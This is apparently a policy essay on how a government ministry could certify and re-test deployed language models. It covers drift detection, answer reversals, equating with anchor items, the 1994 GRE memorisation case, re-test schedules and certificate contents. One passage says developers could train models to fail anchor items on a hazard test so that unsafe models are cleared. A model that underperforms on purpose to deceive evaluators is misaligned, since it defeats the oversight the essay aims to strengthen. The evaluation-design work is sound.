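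Newer methods are cheap enough to run every hour. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities they assigned to the first token of the reply. About a quarter of the services they checked reveal these probabilities. In experiments, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. They monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. None of the providers they asked confirmed a change. Two said they couldn't share details, and two didn't reply.

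The group's 2026 method detects changes using only the model's output. It uses prompts for which two candidates for the first output token are almost equally likely, so a tiny change in the weights can change which is more likely. The group monitored 53 services for 23 days and found that eight changed. In one case, the provider confirmed in its public changelog that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

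These methods suit a classified test because their prompts don't have to be secret. A developer who sees the letter "x" learns nothing about the 200 programs. But the methods can't distinguish a new model from new server software. They could also miss a new filter for questions about security flaws, because it might not affect the answer to "x". *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Gao's method to unofficial resellers, similarly warns that its results can't certify that a service is faithful, because they cover only the samples tested. The ministry can use these checks to decide when to re-test, but not to replace the re-test.

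### The same score with different answers

Suppose a check detects a change, the ministry runs the 200 items again, and the model again gets 180 right, or 90%. It now gets ten programs wrong that the old version got right, and ten right that the old version got wrong. If the ten new errors are all among the 20 programs that control radios, the model may have gone from 18 correct answers on those to eight. The ministry should then stop using it on radios, but can't tell this from the overall score.

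Chen and colleagues found a real case in questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points between the two versions, but 27.9% of its answers changed. GPT-4 fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. Based on these figures, GPT-4 could have gone from right to wrong on as many as 8.2% of the questions and from wrong to right on as many as 4.0%. The true numbers are lower if some answers changed from one wrong option to another.

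Some reversals are due to chance. When Chen and colleagues gave each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice, the March version's answers differed on 2.8% of the questions and the June version's on 7.0%, compared with 27% between versions. The ministry should therefore run each version twice and report how often its answers differ between runs alongside the number of reversals.

Counting reversals also makes a re-test more sensitive. Suppose 15 answers become wrong and five become right, so the score falls from 180 to 170. If the two scores are treated as unrelated, the drop of 5 percentage points has a standard error of 3.3 points and could easily be luck. But if the update had not changed the model's overall accuracy, each of the 20 reversals would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to five would happen only 4% of the time. The ministry would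 have to withhold the list of reversals from the developer, like any other detailed feedback.

### Replacing items without moving the standard

When an exam board writes a new version of a test, it adjusts the pass mark so that passing either version takes the same ability. This is called equating. Boards usually do this by including some of the same items, known as anchors, in both versions.

Suppose 40 of the ministry's 200 items are anchors. Ten models took the old form last year, and ten newer models take the new form this year. Their average scores are:

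| Models and form | 40 anchor items | Whole form |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's models, old form | 84% | 84% |
| This year's models, new form | 88% | 92% |

This year's models scored 4 points higher on identical items, so they would presumably have averaged 88% on the old form. They averaged 92% on the new one, which is therefore 4 points easier. To keep the same standard, the ministry raises the pass mark from 90% to 94%, or from 180 correct answers to 188. If it left the mark at 180, a model with a true rate of 88% on the old form would have a true rate of about 92% on the new one, and its chance of passing would be 88% instead of the 23% it had on the old form.

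Adding 4 points at every level is a simplification, since a form can't be 4 points easier for a model that already scores 98%. Using log-odds, as in the earlier formula for ability and difficulty, gives a mark of 187. Chance error is a bigger problem, because with only ten models in each group, the adjustment has a standard error of roughly 2 points even if the models' answers are independent. The right mark could easily be 184 or 192.

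Anchors also become the most exposed items on the test. If the ministry writes a new form every year and tests 30 models on each, it uses an ordinary item 30 times before retiring it, but uses a permanent anchor 150 times in five years.

A leaked anchor also does more harm than other leaked items. Suppose leaks raise this year's average on the anchors from 88% to 92%, which raises the average on the whole form to 92.8%. The ministry would conclude that models have improved and the new form is only 0.8 points easier, so it would set the mark at 182. A model with a true rate of 88% on the old form would then pass about 75% of the time, even if its developer never saw a leaked item. On a hazard test, developers could cause the opposite error by training their models to fail the anchors. The new form would look much easier than it is, so the ministry would raise the mark and clear models it should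 have stopped.

The ministry can drop any anchor that has suddenly become easier relative to the others. It can also choose new anchors each year, so that each one links only two forms. However, the linking errors accumulate, and after four links with a standard error of 2 points each, the combined standard error is about 4 points.

The ministry can compare the two forms by storing copies of a few dozen open models and running all of them on both forms, on its own machines. This would be hard to do with human candidates. The stored models don't learn anything from the first form, so apart from chance, any difference between their average scores on the two forms comes from the items, and the forms don't need to share any items. The method works well only if some of the models score near the pass mark, which may be difficult to arrange if the best open models are well behind the closed ones.

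### The computerised GRE in 1994

Exam boards learned about exposed questions from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an entrance exam for US graduate schools. The paper version ran four times a year, with different questions each time. The computer version ran almost every day, and according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), the Educational Testing Service (ETS) did not completely change the questions from one day to the next. Two ETS researchers had warned in writing, before the computer version began in 1993, that a group of candidates might each memorize some of the questions and combine them, according to FairTest's *GMAT Cheating Scandal Illustrates Computerized Testing Vulnerability*.

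The test-preparation company Kaplan Educational Centers did this in 1994 to show that it was possible. *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions* (Viadero, 1998) reports that 22 people took the test. They brought back portions of 200 questions, according to FairTest's *ETS and Test Cheating*. *Testing by computer suspended after cheating potential found* (Deseret News, 1994) reported that ETS suspended the computer test until January 3, though it had no evidence that any students had cheated this way. ETS also sued Kaplan, which eventually paid $150,000 and agreed not to memorize and reproduce ETS questions again.

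FairTest is an advocacy group critical of standardized tests, and the company sold courses for this one, so both had reasons to exaggerate the danger. But ETS's president, Nancy Cole, later testified that one or two good memorizers could have given another candidate a substantial advantage. ETS's remedy was to add more pools of items and hundreds of questions, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *ETS postpones changes to GRE format until 1999* (1995).

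The company needed 22 people to memorize test items, but a developer whose own servers run a test can log every item word for word in a single run.

### When to test again

The strictest rule is to test every release. A developer that updates its model monthly would need 12 tests a year. Each test exposes the items again and gives a poor version another chance to pass by luck. The rule also misses silent changes, because nobody reports them as releases.

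A fixed expiry date catches silent changes eventually. If certificates last a year and a single change is equally likely on any day, the ministry will rely on an outdated result for six months on average. It will also spend money re-testing models that haven't changed.

Alternatively, the ministry and the developer can agree in advance which changes are allowed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes its intended changes, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks it expects. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

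It is hard to know in advance which changes to a language model are minor. Kaplan cites experiments in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In others, fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. A plan that allowed "small improvements to tone" would therefore be risky. The ministry could instead set limits on the results. For example, the developer could release an update without a new secret test if it caused no more than 2% extra reversals on a large unclassified test, with no cluster of errors on any one topic. New weights with substantially more training, or a new tool, would always need the secret test.

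The Defense Department's continuous authorization covers software security. A military computer system traditionally gets permission to operate for a fixed period, often three years. Under a 2022 policy, a program can keep its permission for as long as it continuously monitors its security controls, can respond to attacks, and builds its software through an approved process. This suits software that changes every week. But a team can follow an excellent process and still release a model that summarises badly, so the ministry would also need continuous evidence about the quality of the answers, for example from old reports slipped into the analysts' queue.

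The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the Defense Department test models before it awards a contract and again after deployment. A central repository would hold the benchmarks and track model performance over time, and the department would spend another $10 million on testing and research. The memo says there is no consensus on how often to repeat the tests and recommends that the department study the question. A shared repository would make results easier to compare, but if many offices reuse the same test items, developers will probably see them sooner.

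These rules work better together. The ministry could run quick daily checks for silent changes, allow small updates under a plan, and require the secret test for larger ones. An expiry date would still help with changes that all of these miss.

### What a certificate would have to state

"Model A passed" is too vague for anyone to work out whether the pass still applies. The ministry would have to record at least:

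- whether it certified the weights alone or the deployed system, and for what use or against what danger;
- a hash code for the weights, and the versions of the instructions, filters and tools, with the reasoning limit;
- the date, the form of the test, the scoring rule, and the pass mark with its equating error;
- the score with its margin of error, and the number of earlier attempts;
- the reversals since the last certified version, and how often each version disagreed with itself;
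- the changes that void the certificate, and its expiry date.

The ministry could keep the score, the pass mark and the details of the reversals secret and still publish most of the rest. A hospital using the same model could then see, for example, that the ministry had tested it with reasoning turned on and with a filter the hospital lacks. If the model runs on the developer's servers, someone would have to confirm its hash code there after each update.
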